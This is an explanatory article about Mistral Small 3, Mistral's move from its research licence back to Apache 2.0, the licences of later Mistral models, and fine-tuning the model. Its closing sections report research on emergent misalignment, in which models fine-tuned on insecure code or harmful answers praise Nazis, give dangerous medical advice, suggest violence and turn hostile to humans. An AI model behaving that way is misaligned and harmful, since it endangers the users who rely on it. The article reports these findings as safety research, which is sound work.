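# Mistral Small 3 (January 2025) and Mistral's Return to the Apache 2.0 Licence

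## The release and the research licence it replaced

Mistral Small 3 is a language model with 24 billion parameters. The French company Mistral AI released it on 30 January 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and share a work, including commercially, as long as they keep certain notices. The previous model in the same line, released in September 2024 with 22 billion parameters, came under Mistral's own licence, which allowed only non-commercial research. In January 2025 Mistral said it would gradually move its general-purpose models off that research licence.

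Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Mensch had worked at Google DeepMind, and the other two at Meta. The company sells access to its models and licences to run them, and offers many of them as free downloads.

### What Mistral released

A language model stores what it learns in training in its weights, the billions of numbers it uses to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model on their own machine without the developer knowing. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, whatever the licence permits.

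Mistral AI's announcement, *Mistral Small 3* (2025), covers the weights of two models. Mistral trained the base model only to predict text, so it may well continue a question with more questions, as a lot of text on the internet does. Mistral made the instruct model by training the base model further to answer requests. Training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples is called fine-tuning, and anyone with the weights and some computing power can do more of it. Both models have a model card, a page describing the model, its test results and its use, on Hugging Face, the website where developers commonly publish open weights.

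The model's size limits who can run it. Mistral stores each of the 23.6 billion weights in 16 bits, or two bytes, for a total of about 47 GB, and the official repository, Mistral AI's *Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501*, contains a 47.1 GB file. Running the model takes more memory than storing it. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501* lists 60 GB on a graphics processor, which means a server or several cards.

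Quantization gets around this by rounding each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits. This makes the file much smaller but usually loses a little accuracy. In Unsloth AI's *Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501-GGUF*, a third party's collection of quantized copies, the 8-bit version takes up 25.1 GB and the 4-bit version 14.3 GB. Nvidia's RTX 4090, an expensive gaming card, has 24 GB of memory, so the 4-bit version fits with room to spare and the 8-bit version is slightly too large. These sizes explain Mistral's statement that the model, once quantized, runs on a single RTX 4090 or a MacBook with 32 GB of memory.

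Mistral described the instruct model as on par with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight Meta model almost three times its size, and more than three times as fast on the same hardware. An outside firm had people compare anonymous answers to over a thousand unpublished prompts. According to a copy of the model card's text carried by the hosting company FriendliAI, the raters slightly favoured Llama, preferring its answer in 40.8% of comparisons and Mistral's in 35.6%, with ties for the rest. Against Qwen 2.5 32B, an Alibaba model closer in size, Mistral Small 3 won 68% to 26%. These are strong results for a model that runs on a gaming PC, and they gave businesses a reason to care about the licence.

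### From Apache 2.0 to the research licence

Mistral had released its first models under Apache 2.0. Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2023), which announced the first of them, told users they could use it "without restrictions". The company chose the same licence for its next release, announced in Mistral AI's *Mixtral of experts* (2023), and for the larger Mixtral 8x22B in April 2024.

Mistral broke with Apache 2.0 on 29 May 2024, when it released Codestral, a model for writing code, under the new Mistral AI Non-Production License (MNPL). Mistral AI (2024) gave a commercial reason for the licence and did not mention misuse. Other firms were building "high-margin products" with its models, which the company welcomed, but it complained that this did not always "contribute to our success, research, and independence".

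The programmer Simon Willison found the new terms "extremely restrictive". In *Codestral* (2024), he quoted the central clause, which limited the model to "testing, research, Personal, or evaluation purposes in Non-Production Environments" and barred anyone from supplying it as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. According to RTTNews' *Mistral Launches First Generative AI Model Codestral For Coding*, the ban also covered "any internal usage by employees in the context of the company's business activities". On Hugging Face, mrfakename, in *License*, thanked Mistral for a model under these terms and asked whether it might switch to Apache 2.0. The reply was that a switch seemed unlikely, with the relevant clauses and the advice to "stay away from these models".

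Two months after Codestral, Mistral brought in the Mistral Research License (MRL) for Mistral Large 2, which had 123 billion parameters. Businesses could still use that model through Mistral's paid API, as Willison, in *Mistral Large 2*, pointed out, meaning that they sent their requests to Mistral's servers and paid by the amount of text. Other models followed under the MRL before the year was out:

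- the 22-billion-parameter Mistral Small, in September, which customers could run themselves for non-commercial purposes only, according to Mistral AI's *AI in abundance* (2024);
- Ministral 8B, in October, where Mistral AI's *Model Card for Ministral-8B-Instruct-2410* directed commercial users to contact the company;
- Pixtral Large, a 124-billion-parameter model that also reads images, in November, together with an update of Mistral Large. Businesses needed a separate commercial licence even to experiment with Pixtral Large, under the terms in Mistral AI's *Pixtral Large* (2024).

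Mistral kept releasing models under Apache 2.0 during these months. It had announced in May 2024 that it would keep two families of products, one under each kind of licence. Mistral AI's documentation page *Model weights* lists Mistral Nemo, Mathstral, Codestral Mamba and Pixtral 12B, all from that summer and autumn, under Apache 2.0. None of them has more than 12 billion parameters. Except for Ministral 8B, the models that Mistral did not release under Apache 2.0 were the larger ones, which businesses would more plausibly pay for.

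So the January release changed which models were free more than it changed Mistral's principles. In September 2024 the company charged $0.20 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words) and $0.60 per million output tokens for the 22-billion-parameter version of Mistral Small. Anyone could download and sell its successor without paying Mistral. Despite its name, Mistral Small 3 was apparently the fourth model under the label, by the count of Willison (2025).

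### The two licences clause by clause

The table below is based on the MRL as Mistral AI publishes it and on the text of the *Apache License 2.0* (2004) in SPDX, a public catalogue of standard licences. Clause numbers are in brackets.

| | Mistral Research License | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Non-commercial research only (3.2, 9) | No limit |
| Outputs | Mistral claims no ownership, but the research-only limit applies (4.2) | No mention |
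| Derivatives | Permitted, fine-tuned versions included, under the same research-only limit (2.1, 4.3) | Permitted, and the maker may set different terms for them (4) |
| Redistribution | Permitted for research, with a copy of the licence and an attribution notice (2.2); not by a commercial entity, even for free (9) | Permitted for anyone, with a copy of the licence, the existing notices and a mark on changed files (4) |
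| Termination | Mistral may end the licence after a breach, and the user must then delete every copy (7.2) | The copyright licence is perpetual and irrevocable (2) |
| Patents | No express grant | Express grant, which lapses if the user files a patent suit over the work (3) |
| Warranty | None, and the user must indemnify Mistral against claims (5.2, 6.1) | None, and no general duty to indemnify (7, 9) |

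The MRL restricts use mainly through its definition of "Research Purposes". The research must be personal, scientific or academic, and "not directly or indirectly connected to any commercial activities or business operations". For example, company employees may not use the model in their daily tasks or in any activity meant to bring in revenue, which expressly includes tests and proofs of concept. The MRL was stricter on this point than the MNPL, which allowed testing and evaluation outside production.

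The MRL also restricted the use of a model's outputs, whereas the usage clause of the MNPL covered only models and derivatives. A hobbyist could use Mistral Large 2 at home to write a description of a pair of shoes, but a shop could not then put that description on its website, even though Mistral disclaimed any ownership of the text. It is unclear how Mistral would have detected such use.

A person who fine-tuned an MRL model could distribute the result under "additional or different terms" (2.3), as Apache 2.0 also allows, but clause 4.3 kept every derivative under the research-only limit, so those terms could never include permission to make money. Some users on Hugging Face minded this more than anything else in the licence. In *Not MRL again :(*, ProdeusUnity complained that the MRL kept users from putting their fine-tuned versions on commercial hosting services such as Featherless,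 and thought Mistral was "being hostile" to its own community.

The licences' differences on patents and lawsuits matter less in practice than their terms suggest, at least for a small user who holds no patents and sues nobody. Apache 2.0 grants a licence to any patent that the contributor's own work would necessarily infringe. A user who claims in court that the work infringes a patent loses that patent licence but keeps the copyright licence. Under the MRL, a suit over any intellectual property in the model ends all of the user's rights at once (7.3). It is also unclear whether the MRL's general permission to "use" the model covers Mistral's patents, and a dispute over this would be heard in Paris under French law (8.1, 8.2).

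Neither licence lists forbidden harmful uses, and neither mentions weapons, fraud, harassment or using the model to write malware. The MRL mentions malware only to exclude Mistral's liability for damage from it. The closest thing to a conduct rule in the MRL is clause 3.1, which forbids people to pass off a modified model as an official Mistral product. The MRL limited misuse only as a side effect of restricting commercial use. Using Mistral Large 2 to write scam emails breached the licence because it was not non-commercial research, and a bakery using the model to answer orders breached it for the same reason.

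### One company under both licences

Suppose a firm that sells accounting software has years of support tickets. It wants to fine-tune a model on them, let its support staff use the model, and later sell other firms access to it.

The MRL rules out the plan from the first step. Clause 2.1 allows a licensee to create derivatives, but an engineer who fine-tunes the model at work is using it in a daily task for a company. Calling the project a pilot would not exempt it, because the pilot is meant to lead to revenue. The same restriction rules out internal use, and because the draft replies are outputs, the support staff could not send them to customers either. The firm could not sell access because the licence bans distribution by commercial entities. That ban explicitly covers hosted services and would apply even if the firm charged nothing. The firm would have to ask Mistral for a commercial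 licence, which Mistral could grant or refuse "in Mistral AI's sole discretion". If the firm went ahead without asking, Mistral could terminate the licence, and the firm would have to delete both the original model and its fine-tuned version.

With Mistral Small 3 the firm can do all three things without telling anyone. Apache 2.0's duties apply to copies that the firm passes on, and in the first two steps it passes on none. Selling access over the internet does not obviously change this, because customers send questions to the firm's server and never receive the weights. If a customer wants the model on its own machines, the firm has to supply the licence text, keep Mistral's notices and mark the files it changed. It may put its own licence on its modifications, charge whatever it likes and say that the product derives from Mistral Small 3, but it gets no right to trade under Mistral's name.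 Mistral receives nothing from this kind of business, which it had complained about in May 2024, and it cannot take the permission back. If it returned to research licences the following month, the firm would keep its rights in this particular model.

### What control the research licence gave in practice

On paper, the MRL applies to every copy of a model, "regardless of the source" (clause 1.1). In practice, a Hugging Face group that described itself as an "Unofficial Mistral Community org" reposted one of Mistral's MRL models without any licence. In *Legal issue(s)*, patrickvonplaten (2024) reported the repost in December 2024 and asked the group to "either add MRL with gating" and refer to the original repository, or take the copy down. Patrick von Platen worked at Mistral, and the Ministral 8B model card includes him in its team list. The group thanked him and replied "License added".

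Gating is a Hugging Face setting that requires visitors to log in and accept conditions, usually by sharing contact details, before they can download files. The MRL does not require gating, only that anyone who reposts a model for research supply the licence and an attribution notice. Von Platen was therefore entitled to have the licence added. Its absence also gave him some leverage to request gating, since a breach allowed Mistral to terminate the licence and demand deletion. The reply says only that the group had added the licence.

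It was also an easy case, because the host was friendly, the copy was public on a large American website with a reporting button, and nobody disputed the facts. Another user in the same thread wrote, "I do NOT honor licenses. I refuse". If someone like that had breached the licence with files kept on a disk at home, Mistral would have had a good claim in a Paris court but no practical way to discover the breach. The MRL could keep honest companies from using a model and help get public reposts removed, but it could not recover weights that people had already downloaded.

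With Mistral Small 3, the company gave up that legal hold as well, but it kept the gate. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-Small-24B-Base-2501* required visitors to agree to share contact information before downloading the base model, although anyone was free to copy it. Complete copies soon appeared on Hugging Face. The user adamo1139 republished the base weights without the gate in *Mistral-Small-24B-Base-2501-ungated*, with the Apache 2.0 tag attached, and Unsloth AI published another copy as *Mistral-Small-24B-Base-2501*. Von Platen, who is also on the Mistral Small 3 team list, would have had no ground to ask either publisher to add a gate.

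The same user, adamo1139, made an ungated copy of the instruct model. The copy was published on 30 January 2025, the day of the release, according to its listing, *Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501-ungated* (2025), on Featherless, the hosting service that users had complained they could not use under the MRL.

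## The promise to use Apache 2.0 and the licences of later models

At the end of the Mistral Small 3 announcement, Mistral AI said it was "renewing our commitment to using Apache 2.0 license for our general purpose models" and would "progressively move away" from the MRL. Over the next 21 months, it released some models under Apache 2.0, some under new licences with commercial restrictions, and some without public weights. Whether it kept the promise depends partly on what the promise covered.

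### What Mistral promised

The word "renewing" refers to Mistral's commitment in May 2024 to keep releasing some models under Apache 2.0 alongside the restricted ones. Mistral could have kept that commitment by releasing a few small models a year. In January 2025, it added a plan to move away from the MRL.

Mistral did not define "general purpose models", but the end of the paragraph suggests what it meant to exclude. Businesses that needed "specialized capabilities" could "count on additional commercial models". Its examples were knowledge of a particular field, tasks such as code completion, and "increased speed and context" (context is the amount of text a model can take in at once). Speed and context are strange examples, since a chatbot that can read longer documents is no less general. Mistral did not mention size or quality. A bigger and better chatbot is still a general-purpose model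 in ordinary English, so the promise seems to cover it.

"Progressively" sets no deadline and does not specify whether Mistral would change the licences of its old models or only use Apache 2.0 for new ones. Mistral seems to have meant only new ones, since its list of downloadable weights, which includes models from as late as July 2025, still has Ministral 8B, Mistral Large and Pixtral Large under the MRL.

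The paragraph's most definite statement is that the weights would be "free to modify and use in any capacity", as with Mistral Small 3. A licence that excludes large companies, or one line of business, does not meet that standard.

### Reception, ten days after DeepSeek R1

On the day of the release, Willison wrote, "The license is important". He thought Mistral appeared to be leaving the MRL "at least for their core models". The Decoder's *New Mistral Small 3 does more with less under Apache license* reported more firmly that the company was "switching" to Apache 2.0, but noted that it would still sell specialised models.

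The Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1 on 20 January 2025, ten days before Mistral Small 3. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, and DeepSeek released it under the MIT licence, about as permissive as Apache 2.0. In its announcement, Mistral called R1 "a great and complementary piece of open-source technology" and suggested Mistral Small 3 as a base for building reasoning models, but did not connect R1 with the change of licence. Mistral could not have trained a 24-billion-parameter model in ten days, but it could have changed the licence in that time, and a research-only licence would have looked restrictive next to R1's. Mistral also halved the model's API price, to $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens.

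### The models that followed

The last column of the table takes "general purpose" in its ordinary sense, with no limit on size.

| Date | Model | Licence | Fits the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Mistral Small 3.1 | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| May 2025 | Mistral Medium 3 | No public weights | No |
| June 2025 | Mistral Small 3.2 | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| June 2025 | Magistral Small | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
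| June 2025 | Magistral Medium | No public weights | Only if reasoning is a specialised capability |
| December 2025 | Mistral 3 family: Mistral Large 3 and three Ministral 3 models | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| December 2025 | Devstral 2 | Modified MIT | Yes, because it is a coding model |
| March 2026 | Mistral Small 4 | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | Mistral Medium 3.5 | Modified MIT | No |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License | No |

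Mistral has kept its promise most clearly in the Small line. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 3.1* (2025) announced a model that could read images and took in up to 128,000 tokens, four times as many as Mistral Small 3. Mistral could have charged for that under its own exception for "increased speed and context", but it released the base and instruct models under Apache 2.0. The next version, Small 3.2, is also under Apache 2.0, though Wikipedia has mistakenly listed it as proprietary. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 3.2*, the model's documentation page, labels it "Open" and "Apache 2.0", and the company's list of downloadable weights includes it. Hugging Face's *Model Catalog* lists Small 4 under Apache 2.0 as well.

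Medium 3, a general-purpose model that handled text and images, was the first departure from the promise, fourteen weeks after it was made. *Medium is the new large* (Willison, 2025) described the model as "closed source/proprietary". Businesses could run it on their own hardware, with four or more graphics processors, but only as customers of Mistral. Mistral AI's documentation page, *Mistral Medium 3*, labels it "Premier", whereas the pages for the Small models use the label "Open".

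Mistral split its reasoning models the same way in June, releasing free weights for the small one but not the medium one. The difference in quality was modest. According to Mistral AI's *Magistral Small 1.0*, Magistral Medium solved 73.6% of problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and Magistral Small solved 70.7%.

In December 2025 Mistral released the whole Mistral 3 family under Apache 2.0 (Mistral AI, *Introducing Mistral 3*, 2025). The family included Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters and was the company's most capable model at the time. Mistral Large 2, with less than a fifth as many parameters, had been released under the MRL. But Devstral 2, released the same month as Mistral 3, had a licence with a revenue limit, and in 2026 Mistral used a similar licence for a general-purpose model too.

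### The modified MIT licence

The ordinary MIT licence lets people do nearly anything with a work if they keep the copyright notice. Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which covers Devstral 2, begins with much the same wording but excludes large companies. Users may not "exercise any rights under this license" if the worldwide revenue of their company or employer was over $20 million in the preceding month, or about $240 million a year. A company above the limit can use the model through Mistral's hosted service or ask for a commercial licence, which Mistral may refuse.

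Companies below the limit may do everything that the MRL ruled out. The accounting-software firm from the earlier example could fine-tune Devstral 2, let its staff use it and sell access to it without paying, and the licence puts no conditions on the outputs. A big bank could do the same under Apache 2.0, but not under the modified MIT licence. The limit also covers "any derivatives, modifications, or combined works", so the bank would need Mistral's permission even to run a fine-tuned copy bought from the accounting firm.

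Testing revenue month by month has odd results. Suppose a toy company takes $12 million in most months and $30 million in December. Read literally, the licence allows it to use the model in every month except January, because December's revenue exceeds the limit. A start-up whose revenue stays above the limit loses its rights permanently, whereas the copyright licence in Apache 2.0 is perpetual.

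The clause is stricter than the MRL in one respect, because it excludes people based on their employer, regardless of how they use the model. A professor at a university with an income of $300 million a year could study Mistral Large 2 freely, but on a literal reading has no right to download Devstral 2. The same applies to a bank employee who wants to try the model on a hobby project at home. Mistral may not have intended this and seems unlikely to sue a professor, but the text has no exception for research.

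Secondary sites disagree about the terms of Medium 3.5. AI Productivity's *Mistral Medium 3.5 Launches with Open Weights but No Commercial Use* reported that even a freelancer could not use the model for work. Mistral AI's model card, *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*, contradicts this. It describes a licence for "both commercial and non-commercial use with exceptions for companies with large revenue", which would allow a freelancer to use it for work. The card does not give the revenue limit, but Devstral 2's licence has the same name, so its limit is probably the same or close.

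### The Large 4 licence

Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters, on 29 October 2026. Its Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License is also an adaptation of the MIT licence, but it restricts a line of business instead of setting a revenue limit. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, explains that anyone may use, alter, further train and redistribute the model, commercially or not, but a company that runs a "Model as a Service" business with it, directly or through an affiliate, needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use. CodeReport Global's *Mistral Large 4 Setup* (2026) describes the restriction the same way.

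A company is in that business if it lets outsiders use the model through an API or other hosted access and gives them "meaningful control over the inputs", the parameters or the training data. The definition excludes services that only forward requests to a model someone else runs, and products that build the model into particular functions.

The big bank, which may not use Devstral 2, can therefore run Large 4 internally without asking Mistral. The accounting firm can let its support staff use the model, which the MRL forbade, and can sell software with a button that drafts a reply to a customer. Unlike Apache 2.0, the licence does not let it sell other firms direct access to the model. Whether it can offer a chat window where customers type whatever they like is unclear, because the licence does not define "meaningful control". Cornelißen advises anyone building such a product to ask Mistral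 first.

Mistral's licence is worse for small hosting companies than some rival licences. Cornelißen compares its terms with those of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which requires hosting companies to make a separate agreement only once their group's revenue reaches $20 million. Mistral's licence has no such threshold, so even a host with one employee needs an agreement. The hosting service Featherless can sell access to Mistral Small 3 without an agreement but would need one for Large 4.

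This matters more for Large 4 than for a small model, because few people can run Large 4 themselves. CodeReport Global estimates that the weights take up about 525 GB even at 4 bits each. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a quantized version runs on four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 data-centre processors. Most users will therefore need a host, and the licence gives Mistral some control over who can host the model.

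The licence may matter to users when Mistral retires a model. Mistral retired Mistral Small 3 on 30 November 2025, ten months after its release, according to Mistral AI's documentation page *Mistral Small 3.0*. Hugging Face still offers to run the model on a rented graphics card and needs nobody's permission to do so. If Mistral retires Large 4 in the same way, customers without a data centre will have to find a host that has a deal with Mistral.

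### Two readings of the record

On a narrow reading, Mistral promised to stop using the MRL and to keep its small general-purpose models under Apache 2.0, and it did both. None of the later models in the table carries the MRL, and every Small and Ministral model has Apache 2.0. The name "Small" now also covers much larger models, such as Small 4, which has 119 billion parameters, nearly as many as Mistral Large 2. However, Mistral did not give up non-commercial licences altogether. Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), on a French site that checks AI companies' claims, found that Mistral's speech-synthesis model Voxtral TTS came under CC BY-NC 4.0, a standard licence that bans commercial use. Speech synthesis is a specialised task, so this does not break the promise.

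On the broad reading, Mistral promised Apache 2.0 for general-purpose models of every size, and Medium 3, Medium 3.5 and Large 4 all depart from that. Mistral can hardly call Medium 3.5 specialised, since it describes the model on its card as a "flagship merged model" for instructions, reasoning and code. The merger also undermines the exception for coding models. Devstral 2 could have commercial terms because it was for code, but Mistral then replaced it in its coding tool with Medium 3.5, a general-purpose model that also has commercial terms.

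The broad reading is closer to what Mistral wrote. The promise contains no size limit, its exception is about specialised capabilities, and the release of Large 3 under Apache 2.0 suggests that Mistral did not think the promise applied only to small models. By that standard, Mistral kept the promise for the Small line but broke it for its most capable models from 2026.

Some of these departures are worse for users than others. Medium 3 had no public weights, so Medium 3.5 was an improvement for everyone below the revenue limit. Large 4 has a more restrictive licence than Large 3, but most businesses can still do far more with it than they could with Mistral Large 2.

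### Mistral's case and its critics

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called open source essential to keep advanced AI from ending up "concentrated in the hands of a few actors" (Dotson, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4*). In the same statement, he said that other labs had raised hundreds of billions, while Mistral had raised roughly $6 billion in three years. He did not give this funding gap as a reason for the hosting clause, but it is a plausible one. Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens for Large 4. Under Apache 2.0, any cloud company could sell the same model for less, since it would not have to recover the cost of training it. The Large 4 clause addresses Mistral's May 2024 complaint about firms that profited from its models much better than the MRL did, because it restricts almost no one else.

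The company also presents Large 4 as a way for European organisations to control their own AI. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’*, describes the pitch as a model that businesses and governments can eventually run and customise themselves. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* promises "the power to own, customize, and control their AI". The licence gives that power to a ministry with its own data centre. It is less helpful to a hospital that wants a local cloud company to run the model because, as Cornelißen points out, the clause also applies to European hosts. The hospital could avoid American providers, but its host would still need Mistral's consent.

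Some critics have objected to how Mistral uses the word "open". For most of October 2026, developers could try a preview of Large 4 without knowing under what terms Mistral would release the weights. On 9 October, Le Recul found that Mistral's documentation listed the licence as "Coming soon" and that its catalogue labelled the model "OPEN", which is not a licence. Le Recul conceded that Mistral had been frank about the timetable. The complaint became much weaker once Mistral released the weights and the licence, and Cornelißen judged the terms more generous than many had feared.

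Le Recul also found that an answer on Mistral's pricing page described models like Mistral 7B as under Apache 2.0 "for research/individual use" and told readers that "commercial deployments require a Mistral license". This is wrong, because Apache 2.0 allows commercial use, and a business that believed the answer might pay for a permission it already had.

When Medium 3.5 came out, The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5 folds chat, reasoning, and code* called the change of licence "a break from models like Mistral Large 3 and Small 4". Andreas Liesenfeld (2025) of the European Open Source AI Index, which compares how open AI models are, had a more basic objection. He accused Mistral of "open-washing" on the day it released the Mistral 3 family, because the company published the weights but kept the training data secret. Every model in that family was under Apache 2.0, so using that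 licence for everything since January 2025 would not have satisfied him, and Mistral had promised nothing about training data.

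## Mistral Small 3 as a base for fine-tuning

Mistral offered Mistral Small 3 both as a finished assistant and as a starting point for other people's models. The company described it as a "strong base model" on the model card, and in the announcement it told readers who wanted a version with better reasoning to "beat us to it" by building one. The Apache 2.0 licence allowed them to do so. Whether fine-tuning the model was a good idea depended on how Mistral had trained it, how good it already was, and how further training changes a model's behaviour.

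### Training without reinforcement learning or synthetic data

Mistral AI wrote that it had used neither reinforcement learning nor synthetic data, which put the model "earlier in the model production pipeline" than DeepSeek R1. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. To teach mathematical reasoning, for example, a developer might have the model attempt a problem sixteen times, check each final answer, and reinforce the correct attempts. Synthetic data is training text that another model wrote, such as a larger model's worked solutions.

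Developers commonly use reinforcement learning and synthetic data to improve reasoning, so a model trained without them probably has more room to improve. A model trained on another model's answers tends to pick up its habits, including its mistakes and refusals, which a later developer may have to undo. The disadvantage is that the later developer has to do the work Mistral left out.

Fine-tuning need not change all 23.6 billion weights, which reduces the computing resources it requires. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each large table of them. The fine-tuned model replaces each such table *W* with *W* + *sBA*, where *B* and *A* are two thin tables and *s* is a fixed scaling factor. A table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns holds 25 million numbers. At rank 32, *B* has 32 columns and *A* has 32 rows, so together they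 hold 320,000 numbers, or 1.3% as many.

Mistral suggested fine-tuning the model to create "highly accurate subject matter experts", and named legal advice, medical diagnostics and technical support as suitable fields. It also said that banks were evaluating the model for fraud detection and healthcare providers were evaluating it for triage. Mistral listed these uses together without noting that medical errors can do far more harm than errors in technical support.

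### The performance figures of January 2025

The model card that Mistral AI published breaks down the blind comparisons by how strongly the raters preferred one answer.

| Raters' verdict | Against Llama 3.3 70B | Against GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3 better | 19.2% | 20.0% |
| Mistral Small 3 slightly better | 16.4% | 20.4% |
| Tie | 23.6% | 16.0% |
| Other model slightly better | 11.2% | 12.4% |
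| Other model better | 29.6% | 31.2% |

With the two rows on each side added together, Mistral Small 3 narrowly lost to Llama (35.6% to 40.8%) and to OpenAI's small closed model, GPT-4o mini (40.4% to 43.6%). Mistral still called Small 3 an "excellent open replacement" for GPT-4o mini.

The leads may be due to chance. Mistral reported using over a thousand prompts, but every percentage in its table is a multiple of 0.4, or one in 250, which suggests each of the four comparisons used only 250 judgements. If so, Llama won 102 to 89, with 59 ties, and its lead of 5.2 percentage points has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. That result fits Mistral's claim that the two models were on par. But raters who preferred Llama's answer usually preferred it strongly, while those who preferred Mistral's were more evenly split between strong and slight preferences. Mistral kept the prompts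 private, so a developer choosing between the two models can't check which prompts produced the clear losses.

The public benchmark results are also mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, Mistral Small 3 scored 66.3%, almost level with Llama's 66.6% and ahead of GPT-4o mini's 61.7%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 45.3% to Llama's 53.1%. On a mathematics test it scored 70.6%, behind Llama at 74.3%, GPT-4o mini at 76.1% and Qwen 2.5 32B at 81.9%. Qwen also did better on MMLU-Pro and coding, but the raters clearly preferred Mistral Small 3. Mistral acknowledged that human judgements and public benchmarks sometimes "starkly differ" and said it had taken extra care to make the evaluation fair.

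Mistral ran the benchmarks itself and commissioned the human comparisons, so neither is independent evidence. The figures for the base model may be more useful to someone planning to fine-tune it. The base model scored 78.0% on the French version of MMLU, an older knowledge test, but 56.4% on the Korean version, although Mistral lists both languages as supported. A company building a Korean legal assistant would start from a much weaker position than one building a French assistant.

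### What developers built

Nous Research, a company that fine-tunes open models, released DeepHermes 24B, a reasoning version of Mistral Small 3, within about six weeks. When Mistral AI announced Small 3.1 in March 2025, it named DeepHermes as one of several "excellent reasoning models built on Mistral Small 3". According to Nous Research's *GGUF Quantized Models*, the model can write out a long chain of thought before answering or respond like an ordinary chatbot, and the user chooses between the two with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. OpenRouter's *Nous*, a listing on a service that sells access to many models, describes the fine-tuning as distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Nous Research thus added the kind of synthetic data that Mistral had left out. The model's 4-bit version takes up 13 GB, so it still fits on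 a gaming graphics card.

Mistral's own derivatives mostly came from the next version, Small 3.1. They include the reasoning model Magistral Small, the coding model Devstral Small, and the Ministral 3 models of December 2025. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how Mistral made the Ministral 3 models by repeatedly removing parts of the Small 3.1 base model and training what was left to imitate the original.

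Other developers fine-tuned the January model to refuse fewer requests rather than to add abilities. The Dolphin project, which modifies open models in this way, worked with the AI service Venice on a derivative of the instruct model that they advertised as uncensored. Its supporters argue that the person running a model should decide what it may answer. Such a model has legitimate uses, such as helping a novelist write a convincing murderer or a security researcher discuss malware, but it is also more likely to help someone who wants to hurt people.

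### Emergent misalignment

Dolphin's developers meant to change how the model behaved, but fine-tuning can also change a model in ways its developer never intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the users in this data had not asked for insecure code and the answers did not warn them about it. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

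The researchers used two controls to find the cause. In the first, they trained the model on secure answers to the same requests, and it did not become broadly harmful, which suggests that training on code was not enough. In the second, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. That model also behaved normally on the standard questions. They concluded that the effect depended on what the answers implied about the assistant. An assistant helping a teacher has an innocent reason to write vulnerable code, but one that gives it to an unsuspecting user seems malicious, and the model apparently learned to act like a malicious assistant in general.

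The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the well-known rate of about 20% came from eight questions Betley's team picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, which is still alarming for a model fine-tuned only on bad code.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) also reproduced the effect, using secure code as the control. GPT-4o graded answers from 0 to 100 for how well they fit human values. GPT-4.1 scored 93.3 before fine-tuning, 93.6 after fine-tuning on secure code and 41.9 after fine-tuning on insecure code. The open-weight model Qwen3 scored 93.1, 82.1 and 61.0 in the same order, so even harmless fine-tuning lowered its score.

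One explanation is that the fine-tuning wears away earlier safety training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared how likely a Qwen base model, its instruct version and a copy of the instruct version fine-tuned on insecure code were to produce a sentence about wanting to kill humans. The base model and the insecure-code model gave the sentence similarly high probabilities, and the instruct model gave it a much lower one. If Giordani is right, a developer who fine-tunes Mistral's instruct model can damage its safety training without noticing. Starting from the base model avoids most of that risk, because it has little safety training to damage, but the developer must then supply that training from scratch.

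### Evidence on Mistral's models

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of thirteen harmful datasets. They then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and abuse, on questions outside the subject of the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

(*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*),

where *r* is the rate before fine-tuning and *r*′ the rate after. A score of 0 means no change and 1 means that the model misbehaves every time.

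Ministral 3 14B did worst after fine-tuning on harmful answers, with an average of 0.565. Llama 3.3 70B was second worst at 0.306, and a recent Qwen model barely changed, at 0.001. Ministral gave dangerous content on 9.7% of the relevant prompts before fine-tuning and on an average of about 68% afterwards. Its hostility to humans in general rose from 0% to 46%. Copies of the models trained on good answers to the same prompts hardly changed, so the harmful answers caused these increases.

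Mistral Small 3 was not among the eight models, and Ministral is at best a close relative. Mistral's pruning may have made Ministral more fragile than its parent. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on ordinary ability tests, so some of its bad answers may reflect confusion instead of a change of character. Each result also comes from a single training run. Still, someone fine-tuning a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model would be unwise to assume that it is much sturdier than Ministral.

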